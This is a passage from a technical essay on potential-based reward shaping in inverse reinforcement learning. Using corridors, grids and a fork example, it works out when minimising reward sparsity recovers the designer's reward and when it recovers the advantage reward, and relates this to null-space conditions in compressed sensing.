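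A balancing robot that takes $T$ safe steps and then falls has a return of $10 - 10 \times 0.9^T$ under the original reward of +1 per step, and $-10 \times 0.9^T$ under the penalty for falling. These returns differ by a constant, and most people who write "+1 per step" for such a robot would probably accept the penalty as a fair restatement of what they meant. They might even find it clearer, although its size depends more on the discount factor than on how bad a fall is.

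The two rules could still differ in a situation that the original task left out. For example, suppose the robot can sit down, which ends the episode without a fall. A designer who wanted an undamaged robot would be happy with this, and "−10 for falls, 0 otherwise" fits that goal because sitting down earns as much as standing forever. If the robot was supposed to guard a door, sitting down is a failure, and "+1 for each step upright" correctly penalizes it, since the robot gives up a return of 10. Shaping would have put −10 on sitting down too if it had been an option when the potential was added. Either rule could be the intended reward, and the sparser one is the right guess if the designer cared about damage.

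In the survival task, the penalty for falling and the advantage reward coincide only because the robot can avoid falling for certain. If every attempt to stay upright has a 10% chance of ending in a fall, the optimal value satisfies $V^* = 0.9\,(1 + 0.9V^*)$, so $V^*$ is about 4.74. The advantage reward, before averaging over outcomes, is then +0.53 for a safe step and −4.74 for a fall. Shaping with $\Phi = 10$ still gives 0 for a safe step and −10 for a fall, because the shaped rewards for individual transitions don't depend on the probabilities. The pure penalty is therefore still a sparse member of the class, but it is no longer the advantage reward.

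### Measuring sparsity on an expert's data

Someone inferring a reward from demonstrations may have only the expert's transitions on which to measure sparsity. In a deterministic world with an optimal expert, choosing the sparsest reward on those transitions always selects the advantage reward or one indistinguishable from it on the data. The proof takes three steps.

1. In a deterministic world the luck term is zero, so the advantage reward on any transition is exactly $A^*(s,a)$.
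2. An optimal expert takes only actions with $A^*(s,a) = 0$. Every entry on the expert's data is therefore zero.
3. The count, the total and the logarithmic cost all have a minimum of zero, and the advantage reward reaches it.

None of these steps uses the designer's reward. A goal reward, a survival reward and a table of random numbers would each shrink to zero on data from an expert who was optimal for it. In the corridor, the goal reward scores 1 on a run from A to G because the expert collects the reward at the end, so the shaped reward, which scores 0, is sparser.

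The data determine part of the potential. A shaped reward of zero on an expert transition means $\Phi(s) = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s')$, and following these equations to the end of the run gives $\Phi(s) = V^*(s)$ at every state the expert visited. If the recording stops before the end, the data constrain the potential less. For example, a recording of the corridor that ends in B contains only the step from A to B, where the goal reward is also zero.

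States that the expert never visited can have any potential. Suppose the corridor also has a side room C, connected only to A, with no reward for entering or leaving. With $\Phi(A) = 0.9$, $\Phi(B) = 1$ and $\Phi(C) = 5$, the shaped reward is $0.9 \times 5 - 0.9 = 3.6$ for entering C and $0.9 \times 0.9 - 5 = -4.19$ for returning to A. This reward is still zero on every transition in the expert's data, but a reader could wrongly infer from it that the designer wanted the agent to enter C.

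Small departures from the assumptions affect the count and the total differently. Suppose the expert waits once in A on every run and then goes straight to G. Per run, the advantage reward now has one non-zero entry, for the wait, and the goal reward has one, for the arrival, so the count no longer separates them. The totals still do, at 0.09 for the advantage reward and 1 for the goal reward. On deterministic data, the total of the advantage reward is the undiscounted sum of the return lost to each of the expert's mistakes, so it stays small when the expert is competent.

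Randomness weakens the result more. An optimal expert in the coin game always flips, and sees rewards of $1-\Phi$ and $-\Phi$ equally often. The expected total absolute reward is $\tfrac12|1-\Phi| + \tfrac12|\Phi|$, which equals 0.5 for every $\Phi$ between 0 and 1, so the original reward, the advantage reward and every reward between them tie. Averaging over next states before measuring sparsity would make the advantage reward zero for the expert's actions again, but would also bring back the original problem.

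A sparsity penalty needs transitions that the expert avoided if it is to say anything about what the designer wrote.

### The log of the policy

Real experts are rarely optimal at every step. Inverse reinforcement learning often assumes instead that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, measured by the entropy of the action probabilities. With the bonus at its standard weight of 1, such an expert takes each action with a probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. Here $Q$ includes future bonuses, and the value of a state is

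$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

The probability of an action is then $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$. Taking logarithms and writing out $Q$ gives the identity that Kang calls the soft advantage:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big] - V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the expected reward after shaping with $\Phi = V$. So the logarithm of the expert's policy, from which Belomestny and colleagues start, belongs to the shaping class of the designer's reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves this. This log-policy has the same role as the advantage reward has for a perfect expert, and one can estimate it from the actions alone, without knowing the dynamics.

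The corridor shows how close the two are. Let G pay 20, so that the reward outweighs the entropy bonus. Solving the equations for $V$ gives about 18.20 in A and 20.03 in B, and dividing the log probabilities by 20 puts them on the old scale:

| Action | Probability | Log probability | Divided by 20 | Advantage reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in A | 16.2% | −1.82 | −0.091 | −0.09 |
| A to B | 83.8% | −0.18 | −0.009 | 0 |
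| B to A | 2.6% | −3.65 | −0.182 | −0.19 |
| B to G | 97.4% | −0.03 | −0.001 | 0 |

The numbers nearly agree, but the entries that were zero no longer are. A logarithm is zero only for a probability of 1, and this kind of expert gives every available action some chance, so an entry can be zero only in a state with a single action. Two equally good actions each have probability at most one half, so their logs are at most −0.69 even if neither is a mistake. Measured by the number of nonzero entries, the log of the policy is about as far from sparse as a reward can be.

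It doesn't minimise the total either, at least when $\gamma < 1$ and every state offers a choice. All its entries are negative, so lowering the potential by a small amount $\delta$ at every non-terminal state moves each entry closer to zero, by $\delta(1-\gamma)$, or by $\delta$ if the step ends the episode. The total therefore falls no matter how one weights the transitions.

People use this representative for other reasons. Like every member of the class, it preserves the differences in value between policies, so an economist who only wants to compare policies in the existing environment can work with $\log \pi$, as van der Laan and colleagues do, without having to choose a representative.

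This shaping can also arise unintentionally. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learning agent, while the agent tries to make them indistinguishable. The classifier contains a score that researchers would like to interpret as a reward. Kang shows that in a deterministic environment, this score equals $\log \pi$ if the agent matches the expert exactly and the classifier is flexible enough. Separating a reward from the score takes further assumptions, including that the designer's reward depends only on the state and that the transitions connect the states well enough to rule out other ways of splitting the score.

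## When minimising total reward returns the goal reward and when it returns the advantage

If we measure sparsity only on an expert's moves, the advantage reward is the sparsest, whatever reward the designer wrote. If every possible transition counts equally, the advantage reward isn't always the sparsest. In the two-room corridor, minimising the number of nonzero rewards gives a different answer from minimising the total reward, and a longer corridor shows what decides between the two answers.

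### A longer corridor

A corridor has rooms numbered from 1 to $n$ by their distance from the goal. Room 1 is next to the goal, and room $n$ has a wall behind it. In every room the agent can move towards the goal or away from it, but moving away in room $n$ leaves it in the same room. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other moves earn 0. The corridor with rooms A and B is the case $n = 2$, where waiting in A corresponds to moving into the wall.

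The optimal value of room $k$ is $\gamma^{k-1}$. An agent in room $k$ that moves away has to come back, which wastes two steps and loses $\gamma^{k-1} - \gamma^{k+1}$. Bumping against the wall wastes one step and loses $\gamma^{n-1} - \gamma^n$. For $n = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ this gives:

| Move | Goal reward | Advantage reward |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 → goal | 1 | 0 |
| Other moves towards the goal (three) | 0 | 0 |
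| Room 1 → room 2 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Room 2 → room 3 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Room 3 → room 4 | 0 | −0.1539 |
| Room 4 → wall | 0 | −0.0729 |
| Count | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 0.588 |

The goal reward has the smaller count and the advantage reward has the smaller total. The class contains infinitely many other rewards, though, and one of them might have a smaller total still. To rule this out, write $x_k$ for $\Phi(k)$. The total of an arbitrary member is

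$$|1 - x_1| + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\big(|\gamma x_{k+1} - x_k| + |\gamma x_k - x_{k+1}|\big) + (1-\gamma)|x_n|.$$

One can minimise this room by room, starting at the wall.

1. The bump costs $(1-\gamma)|x_n|$. Call the factor $c_n = 1 - \gamma$.
2. Suppose everything beyond room $k+1$, including its own bump if it has one, costs at least $c\,|x_{k+1}|$, for some positive $c$ smaller than $1+\gamma$. Hold $x_k = x$ fixed, say positive, and choose $y = x_{k+1}$ to minimise $|\gamma y - x| + |\gamma x - y| + c|y|$. As $y$ rises from 0 to $\gamma x$ the sum falls at rate $1 + \gamma - c$. Beyond $\gamma x$ it rises, and a negative $y$ only makes it larger. So the best choice is $y = \gamma x$. If $x$ is negative the same argument applies with the signs reversed.
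3. Substituting $y = \gamma x$ gives a cost of $(1 - \gamma^2 + \gamma c)|x|$. The factor for room $k$ is therefore $c_k = 1 - \gamma^2 + \gamma c_{k+1}$.
4. Subtracting both sides from $1+\gamma$ gives $1 + \gamma - c_k = \gamma\,(1 + \gamma - c_{k+1})$. This gap is $2\gamma$ at the wall and shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ with each room, so it never closes, as step 2 requires. In room 1 it is $2\gamma^n$, and $c_1 = 1 + \gamma - 2\gamma^n$.
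5. What remains is $|1 - x_1| + c_1|x_1|$. This is a straight line between $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$ and rises outside that interval, so the minimum is at one of the two ends.

At $x_1 = 0$ all the potentials are zero and the reward is the goal reward, with total 1. At $x_1 = 1$ each potential is $\gamma$ times the one before it, so $\Phi = V^*$ and the reward is the advantage reward, with total $1 + \gamma - 2\gamma^n$. No other member of the class has a total below the smaller of these two. For four rooms the advantage reward's total is $1.9 - 2 \times 0.6561 = 0.588$, as in the table, and for two rooms it is 0.28, as found earlier.

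### Where the switch comes

The advantage reward has the smaller total when $1 + \gamma - 2\gamma^n < 1$, or

$$\gamma^{n-1} > \tfrac12.$$

The left-hand side is the optimal value of the room at the wall. So minimising the total returns the advantage reward if the farthest room is worth more than half of what the goal pays, and the goal reward if it is worth less. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the switch comes between seven rooms and eight:

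| Rooms | Value of the farthest room | Advantage total | Advantage count | Least total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 2 | Advantage |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.588 | 4 | Advantage |
| 7 | 0.531 | 0.943 | 7 | Advantage |
| 8 | 0.478 | 1.039 | 8 | Goal |
| 20 | 0.135 | 1.657 | 20 | Goal |

If the value is exactly one half, as with two rooms and $\gamma = 0.5$, the goal reward, the advantage reward and all their mixtures tie.

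The size of the reward at the goal has no effect on which reward minimisation returns, but the discount factor has a large effect. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the advantage reward has the smaller total in every corridor of up to 69 rooms. In a corridor of 20 rooms, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 would change the result from the goal reward to the advantage reward, even if the designer only wanted a more patient agent and still intended the same goal.

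The margin is also modest when the goal reward has the smaller total. The advantage total stays below $1 + \gamma$ however long the corridor is, so it is always less than twice the goal reward's total of 1. The ratio has no limit when the advantage has the smaller total. At $\gamma = 0.999$, for example, the advantage total for four rooms is about 0.007.

Minimising the count always returns the goal reward if there are at least two rooms. Take two neighbouring rooms with potentials $x$ and $y$. After shaping, both moves between them have zero reward only if $x = \gamma y$ and $y = \gamma x$, which requires both potentials to be zero. If just one potential is zero, both moves have non-zero reward.

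- If $x_1 \neq 1$, the step into the goal still has a non-zero reward, and so does at least one move between neighbouring rooms. The count is at least 2.
- If $x_1 = 1$, the step into the goal is zero. If $x_2 = 0$, both moves between rooms 1 and 2 are non-zero. If $x_2 \neq 0$, at least one of them is, and going on from room 2 one finds another non-zero entry, either between rooms 2 and 3 or, if room 2 is the last, at the wall. The count is again at least 2.

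The goal reward is therefore the only member with just one non-zero entry. With a single room, it ties with a reward of −0.1 for bumping against the wall, which also has one non-zero entry.

### A condition for getting the designer's reward back

The corridor calculation weighs the change that a potential makes at the goal against the changes it makes elsewhere. The same comparison works for any finite world. Let $S$ be the set of transitions on which the designer's reward $R$ is non-zero, and let $G_t = \gamma\Phi(s'_t) - \Phi(s_t)$ be the change that a potential makes to transition $t$. Suppose that

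$$\sum_{t \notin S} |G_t| > \sum_{t \in S} |G_t|$$

for every potential that changes anything at all. Then $R$ has a smaller total than every other member of its class. In words, every non-zero potential must change the unrewarded transitions by more, in total, than the rewarded ones. (If $\gamma = 1$ and there is no terminal state, a constant potential changes nothing, and the condition ignores it.)

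The proof takes two lines. On a rewarded transition, $|R_t + G_t|$ is at least $|R_t| - |G_t|$. On an unrewarded one $R_t$ is zero, so the shaped reward is just $G_t$. Adding these up,

$$\sum_t |R_t + G_t| \;\ge\; \sum_{t \in S} |R_t| - \sum_{t \in S} |G_t| + \sum_{t \notin S} |G_t| \;>\; \sum_{t \in S} |R_t|.$$

With unequal weights the same proof works if each term carries its weight.

The condition depends only on where the reward is non-zero, not on its sizes or signs. It may therefore be somewhat stronger than necessary for a particular reward, but it cannot be weakened and still cover every reward on $S$. If some potential violates it, consider the reward that equals $-G_t$ on $S$ and zero elsewhere. Shaping this reward with the same potential makes it zero on $S$ and $G_t$ on the other transitions, and the total is no larger. In the corridor, $S$ is a single transition, so all rewards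 on it are multiples of one another and the condition is exact. The step into the goal changes by $|x_1|$ and the other moves change by at least $c_1|x_1|$, so the condition holds exactly when $c_1 > 1$.

A reward can satisfy the condition without having the smallest count. For the balancing robot at $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of $c$ changes the reward for each safe action by $0.1|c|$ and the reward for falling by $|c|$. With two to nine safe actions, the reward of +1 per step therefore satisfies the condition, even though the single penalty for falling has a smaller count.

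### The same problem in compressed sensing

Compressed sensing studies how to reconstruct a signal with few non-zero entries from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. Many candidates fit the measurements, and they differ by vectors that the measurements cannot detect, which form the null space. The usual method picks the candidate with the smallest sum of absolute values. It recovers every signal whose non-zero entries lie in a given set of positions if and only if each non-zero vector in the null space has less than half of its sum of absolute values on those positions. This condition is called the null-space property. *Joint-sparse recovery from multiple measurements* (2009) credits the theorem to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen. In a shaping class, the undetectable vectors are the shaping terms, and the null-space property becomes the condition above.

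An older problem has an even closer form. In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candes and Tao (2004) consider a sender who encodes a message $f$ as $Af$ and a receiver who gets $y = Af + e$, where $e$ is zero except at a few corrupted positions. They recover $f$ by choosing $g$ to minimise the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $y - Ag$. For a shaping class, $y$ is any member one starts from, $f$ is the unknown potential, and $e$ is the designer's sparse reward. Someone looking for the designer's reward therefore wants $e$, which the receiver would discard after recovering the message.

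A small fraction of rewarded transitions does not by itself guarantee that minimising total reward will find the designer's reward. In tests with random codes that had twice as many entries as unknowns, Candes and Tao recovered the message exactly as long as fewer than about 17% of the entries were corrupt. The corridor has the same proportions, with $2n$ moves and $n$ potentials. The designer's reward occupies one entry in 14, or 7%, with seven rooms and $\gamma = 0.9$, and one entry in 138 with 69 rooms and $\gamma = 0.99$, yet minimising the total fails to find it in both cases. In a random code every unknown affects every entry, so an error in one unknown changes them all. A wrong potential in one room changes only the rewards for moves into and out of that room, and if neighbouring rooms are wrong by nearly the same amount, the rewards for moves between them hardly change either.

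*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves a stronger result under a stronger assumption. If the null-space property holds for every set of $k$ positions, minimising the total also minimises the number of non-zero entries whenever some candidate has at most $k$ of them. The balancing robot shows why the property must hold for every set. With five safe actions, it holds for those five positions but fails for the position of the fall, which is the only non-zero entry in the sparser candidate.

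For one particular reward the signs can help. *Necessary and Sufficient Null Space Condition for Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2018) gives the exact requirement for a single sparse vector, which in terms of rewards is

$$\sum_{t \in S} \operatorname{sign}(R_t)\,G_t + \sum_{t \notin S} |G_t| > 0$$

for every potential that changes anything. Suppose two rooms X and Y have a door that charges 1 in each direction, and a free slide that leads only from X to Y, with $\gamma = 1$. If Y has potential $c$ and X has potential 0, the door's two rewards become $-1 + c$ and $-1 - c$, and the slide's becomes $c$. The total is at least $2 + |c|$, so the charges are the unique minimum even though two of the three transitions carry reward. If the door instead paid 1 from X to Y and charged 1 for the way back, $c = -1$ would cancel both and leave only −1 on the slide. The total would drop from 2 to 1. A potential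 can easily remove payments that have opposite signs in opposite directions, because that is the pattern it produces itself.

### Without discounting, a condition on boundaries

At $\gamma = 1$ the shaping term is the difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which Jenner and colleagues identify with the ordinary gradient of a function on a graph. It is then enough to check every way of dividing the states into two groups, rather than every potential. Minimising the total returns every reward on $S$ if and only if, for each boundary between two groups that any transition crosses, fewer than half of the crossing transitions belong to $S$. Terminal states must all lie on the same side of the boundary, since they all have potential zero.

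One half of the proof follows directly from giving potential 1 to the states in the group without the terminal states and 0 to the others. The reward on each transition that crosses the boundary then changes by 1 in size and the other rewards stay the same, so the general condition reduces to a comparison of two counts.

The other half follows from counting the transitions that cross each level of the potential. A level $\lambda$ separates the states with potential above $\lambda$ from those with potential below it. A transition between states with potentials 2 and 5 crosses every level from 2 to 5, a range of length 3, which is also the size of the change in potential. For any set of transitions, the sizes of these changes therefore add up to the number of transitions crossing level $\lambda$, integrated over all $\lambda$. *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation*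 (2013) gives this as the coarea formula for graphs. So if more unrewarded than rewarded transitions cross every level that any transition crosses, the sizes of the changes add up to more over the unrewarded transitions.

*What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered* (Kaba, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) proves a mirror image of this rule for signals on the edges of a network when only the net flow at each node is known. Signals that are non-zero only on a given set of edges can be recovered if and only if that set contains fewer than half the edges of every simple cycle. The paper also proves that it is enough to check the null-space vectors whose sets of non-zero positions are minimal. For shaping in a connected world, these vectors correspond to the boundaries that leave both sides connected.

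A terminal goal fails the test. If the boundary is drawn around the goal, every transition that crosses it enters the goal and earns the reward. No transition leaves the goal, because the episode ends there. All of the crossing transitions therefore carry reward, but the test allows fewer than half. The potential for this boundary is 1 everywhere outside the goal, and it is the same potential that erased the goal reward in the two-room corridor at $\gamma = 1$.

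With $\gamma$ below 1, the same potential removes the reward at the goal and penalises every other transition by $1 - \gamma$. This is the step penalty that many designers use to make an agent hurry. In any world with a terminal goal, if $k$ transitions enter the goal with reward 1 each and $N$ other transitions have reward 0, the goal reward has a total of $k$ and the step penalty has a total of $(1-\gamma)N$. Minimising the total therefore cannot return the goal reward when $\gamma$ is above $1 - k/N$. A larger $N$ moves this threshold closer to 1, but the threshold always stays below 1.

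The multipliers that proved 0.28 to be the minimum for the two-room corridor give another way to see the reversal. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) fits scores to pairwise comparisons by minimising the total misfit, which is the same problem at $\gamma = 1$ with scores in place of potentials. It shows that the minimum equals the largest possible match between the data and a flow that carries at most 1 on each edge and has equal inflow and outflow at every node. In a corridor, this balance is required of the rooms but not of the terminal goal. If every room balances, the net flow into the goal is zero, and so is the least total. With discounting, each room's outflow must instead equal $\gamma$ times its inflow. The multipliers −1, −0.8, −1 and 0.28 satisfy this rule at $\gamma = 0.9$. Room A sends out −1.8, which is 0.9 times the −2 it receives, and room B sends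 out −0.72, which is 0.9 times the −0.8 it receives. Net flow can reach the goal only because of this difference between inflow and outflow, which vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### A grid with a goal in the corner

A grid has many routes to the goal, and so has many more unrewarded transitions than rewarded ones. An example is a 10 × 10 grid, the size Jenner and Gleave used in their experiments, with four moves and a stay action. Moving into a wall leaves the agent in place. One corner is a terminal goal that gives a reward of 1 on arrival. The other 99 cells have five actions each, which makes 495 transitions, and only two of them enter the goal. The goal reward therefore has count 2 and total 2.

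The 18 cells along the two walls that meet at the goal have one best move each, and the other 81 have two. That makes 180 optimal actions, and the advantage reward is non-zero on the remaining 315. A cell at distance $d$ from the goal has value $\gamma^{d-1}$. Staying or hitting a wall there loses $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{d-1}$, and moving away loses $(1-\gamma^2)\gamma^{d-1}$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the losses over the whole grid add up to about 6.4 for staying or hitting a wall and about 16.4 for moving away, or 22.8 in total.

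So the goal reward beats the advantage reward at $\gamma = 0.9$, but this leaves the rest of the class. The corridor settles it. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two cells next to the goal. From $a$, a row of nine cells runs along the wall to the far corner, and another row of nine runs from $b$ along the other wall. The moves within each row, together with the bump at its far end, form a corridor with $n = 9$. By the recursion, a potential changes the unrewarded transitions in the first row by at least

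$$(1 + 0.9 - 2 \times 0.9^9)\,|\Phi(a)| \approx 1.125\,|\Phi(a)|,$$

and those in the second row by at least $1.125\,|\Phi(b)|$. The rows have no transitions in common. The two rewarded transitions change by $|\Phi(a)|$ and $|\Phi(b)|$, so the unrewarded ones change by more whenever either potential is non-zero. If both are zero, the rewarded transitions do not change at all, while any other cell with a non-zero potential changes its own stay action. The condition holds, and the goal reward is the unique minimum. The other 81 cells play no part in the argument.

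With larger discount factors the comparison shifts:

| $\gamma$ | Goal total | Advantage total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 22.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 4.55 |
| 0.996 | 2 | 1.91 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 0.49 |

At $\gamma = 0.999$ the advantage reward's total is about a quarter of the goal reward's, although it still has 315 non-zero entries and the goal reward has 2. Its total is smaller because most of its entries are close to −0.001 or −0.002, while the goal reward's two entries are each 1. A person reading the two rewards would probably still consider the goal reward the smaller one.

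The argument from the two rows works up to $\gamma \approx 0.917$. Also counting the stay actions and the bumps into the side wall along each row extends it to about 0.967. From there to the crossing near 0.996, the goal reward still has a smaller total than the advantage reward, but the rows alone no longer rule out a third member of the class with a smaller total than both. On a 100 × 100 grid with the same actions, the step penalty has a smaller total than the goal reward only above $\gamma \approx 0.99996$.

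### Goals that keep paying

All of these results assume that the terminal goal has a potential of zero. Someone programming the search might easily miss this, because the end of an episode is often represented by a state that leads only to itself, and Jenner and colleagues note that terminal states can always be modelled this way. If the search can also choose the goal's potential, it finds a reward function with a lower total. In the four-room corridor at $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose $\Phi(\text{goal}) = -1/0.9$ and every room has a potential of zero. The reward for arriving becomes $1 - 1 = 0$, and each later step in the goal earns $(1 - 0.9)/0.9 \approx 0.11$. The total is 0.11, compared with 0.588 for the advantage reward and 1 for the goal reward. An endless stream of small rewards with the same discounted value has replaced the single reward for arriving. This is legitimate if the agent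 keeps collecting rewards in the goal, but if an implementation stops the episode on arrival, the agent never receives any of them.

A designer may also intend to reward the agent repeatedly for staying at the goal. Suppose the goal is an ordinary room that the agent can leave, and the agent earns 1 each time it stays there but nothing for entering. Minimising total reward then returns the designer's original reward at every discount factor up to and including $\gamma = 1$.

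The reason is that a transition from a state to itself is hard for a potential to change. Staying in the goal changes by only $(1-\gamma)|\Phi(\text{goal})|$. With $n$ other rooms, the goal is the first room of a corridor of $n + 1$, so by the recursion the unrewarded moves change by at least

$$\big(1 + \gamma - 2\gamma^{n+1}\big)|\Phi(\text{goal})| = \big[(1 - \gamma) + 2\gamma(1 - \gamma^n)\big]|\Phi(\text{goal})|.$$

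For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 this is larger than the change to the stay action, so the condition holds. At $\gamma = 1$ the boundary test gives the same answer, because staying in place crosses no boundary.

The advantage reward now becomes expensive. To cancel a payment of 1 per step, the potential at the goal has to be $1/(1-\gamma)$, and every mistake elsewhere is then measured against a lifetime of payments. With four other rooms the two kinds of goal behave like this:

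| | Advantage total, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Advantage total, $\gamma = 0.999$ | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal goal, 1 on arrival | 0.588 | 0.007 | 1 |
| Ordinary room, 1 for each stay | 7.19 | 8.98 | 1 |

The more patient an agent is, the less it loses from each step of delay in reaching a single reward. When it is heading for a stream of rewards, each step of delay loses it about one reward, however patient it is.

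The same proof works for the 10 × 10 grid if each use of the stay action in the corner gives a reward of 1, because a single row along the wall has enough unrewarded moves.

Programs often attach the reward to a state instead, so that every step that starts in the goal earns 1. In the corridor with four other rooms, staying and leaving each earn 1, for a total of 2. At $\gamma = 0.9$, setting $\Phi(\text{goal}) = 1$ and every other potential to zero reduces the reward for staying to 0.9, removes the reward for leaving and adds 0.9 for arriving. The total drops to 1.8, the minimum for the class. Three entries now differ from what the designer wrote, but a reader would still easily see which room the agent is supposed to be in.

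## Equally sparse rewards that point to different goals

In the discounted corridor with two or more rooms, only the goal reward has a single non-zero entry, provided the agent can turn round in every room. If the agent can only go forward, shaping can move the reward to an earlier step on the route without creating any other non-zero entries. The original and shaped rewards are then equally sparse, but a reader would take them to describe quite different goals.

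### A fork with five answers

An agent at a start state S has two actions, A and B. A leads through $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with no further choices, to a goal that gives a reward of 1 on arrival. B ends the episode with no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, choosing A has value $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rewards of the two choices, and $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ for the rewards of the steps out of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. Shaping preserves the difference in return between the two possible runs, so every member of the class satisfies

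$$r_A + 0.9\,r_1 + 0.81\,r_2 + 0.729\,r_3 - r_B = 0.729.$$

There is no other condition. The reward has five entries and the class has four free potentials, so the class contains every solution of this one equation. A reward of zero everywhere isn't a solution, but any one of the five entries can satisfy the equation alone:

| Only non-zero entry | Size | $\Phi(S), \Phi(a_1), \Phi(a_2), \Phi(a_3)$ |
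|---|---|---|
| $a_3$ → goal ("finish A") | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| $a_2$ → $a_3$ | 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| $a_1$ → $a_2$ | 0.81 | 0, 0, 0.9, 1 |
| Choosing A ("start A") | 0.729 | 0, 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
| Choosing B ("avoid B") | −0.729 | 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

The count ties all five. "Avoid B" is the advantage reward, since its potential is $V^*$.

The total does distinguish these rewards, but "finish A", the one the designer wrote, has the largest total of the five. No coefficient in the equation is larger than 1 in size, so the absolute values of the entries must add up to at least 0.729. Only rewards placed entirely on the two choices at S reach that minimum, because the later steps have smaller coefficients. "Start A" and "avoid B" therefore tie for the smallest total, along with mixtures such as 0.5 for A and −0.229 for B. The logarithmic cost is also lowest for "start A" and "avoid B", but it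 is higher for the mixtures.

All of these rewards are natural. Employers offer bonuses on completion, payments at milestones, and signing bonuses, and they penalize workers for turning a job down. A worker with this discount factor and these two options would respond to each in the same way. The rewards stop being interchangeable if the options change, for instance if someone opens a shortcut to the goal.

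Small changes to the fork break some of the ties. If the episode can end with nothing in three ways, "avoid B" needs three entries. If two actions lead from S to $a_1$, "start A" needs two. If the agent can walk back along A, every reward except "finish A" needs at least two, by the same argument as in the corridor. Counting entries therefore favours narrow points that every successful run has to pass through. The goal is often such a point, but the only door on the way to the goal is one too.

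Watching the expert under a different discount factor can also help, if its choices are noisy enough that their probabilities reveal how much it prefers A. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two such experts with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics determine the reward up to a constant, if their situations differ enough. In the fork, an expert with the usual entropy bonus chooses A 67.5% of the time at $\gamma = 0.9$ under all five rewards. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it still chooses A 67.5% of the time under "start A", but only 53.1% of the time under "finish A", which now makes A worth only 0.125.

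"Start A" and "avoid B" stay tied even then. They differ only by 0.729 added to the rewards for both choices at S, which the agent leaves immediately and never revisits. As Cao and colleagues observe, adding a constant to the rewards of such a state doesn't change any decision.

### Charging for every step

Let the designer of the four-room corridor charge 1 for each move, with no discounting, so that all eight transitions have a reward of −1. The optimal value of room $k$ is $-k$, and shaping by it leaves −2 for each step away from the goal, −1 for bumping into the wall, and nothing for steps towards the goal. The table includes a second reward from the same class, with potentials −1, 0, 1 and 2 in rooms 1 to 4:

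| Moves | Designer's reward | Advantage reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 → goal | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other steps towards the goal (three) | −1 each | 0 | −2 each |
| Steps away from the goal (three) | −1 each | −2 each | 0 |
| Room 4 → wall | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Count | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The reversed reward gives the agent −2 for each step toward the goal and 0 for each step away. It still leads to the right behaviour, because the agent must later make up for every step away with an extra step toward the goal, which earns another −2. Someone who saw this reward without context would probably conclude that the designer wanted to keep the agent away from the goal.

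Every reward in the class has at least four non-zero entries, because shaping can't change the sum of rewards around a loop when $\gamma = 1$. Going from room 1 to room 2 and back gives a sum of $-2$, as does going back and forth between rooms 2 and 3 or between rooms 3 and 4. Bumping into the wall is a loop of one move with a reward of $-1$. Since these four sums are non-zero, each loop must contain a non-zero entry, and no two of the loops share a transition.

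The step into the goal belongs to none of the loops, so any reward that reaches this minimum must give it zero, which fixes $\Phi(1) = -1$. For each pair of neighbouring rooms, let $d = \Phi(k+1) - \Phi(k)$. The step towards the goal then has reward $-1-d$ and the step away has $-1+d$. The minimum requires one of these to be zero, so $d$ must be 1 or −1. The three pairs can be set independently, which gives $2^3 = 8$ rewards. Two of them are the advantage reward and the reversed one. The other six penalize steps towards the goal in some parts of the corridor and steps away from it in others. With 20 rooms, there would be $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ such rewards.

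The total of the absolute values doesn't break the tie. In each loop, they add up to at least the absolute value of the loop's sum, so the smallest possible total is $2+2+2+1 = 7$. All eight rewards have this total, as does every reward in between, with each $d$ anywhere from −1 to 1. If all three $d$ values are zero, the reward is −1 for every move except the last, which gets 0. This is almost exactly what the designer wrote, but minimizing the number of non-zero entries would never select it because it has seven.

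Any discounting removes the tie in the count. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Phi = -10$ in every room, an ordinary move earns $-1 - 9 + 10 = 0$ and arriving at the goal earns $-1 + 10 = 9$. This is the sparsest member, since no other has just one non-zero entry. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the reward at the goal is 999. The smallest total barely changes, from 7 at $\gamma = 1$ to about 6.98 at $\gamma = 0.999$. The designer penalized time in all these cases, but the sparsest member by count is a single reward at the goal when $\gamma < 1$ and any of eight odd-looking sets of penalties when $\gamma = 1$.

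A similar lower bound holds with discounting. Jenner and colleagues show that shaping changes the returns of two routes equally if they have the same start, end and length. If two such routes have different returns, every reward function in the class must therefore have a non-zero entry on at least one of them. If several of these pairs have no transitions in common, each pair requires its own non-zero entry.

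### Asking for a reward that depends only on the state

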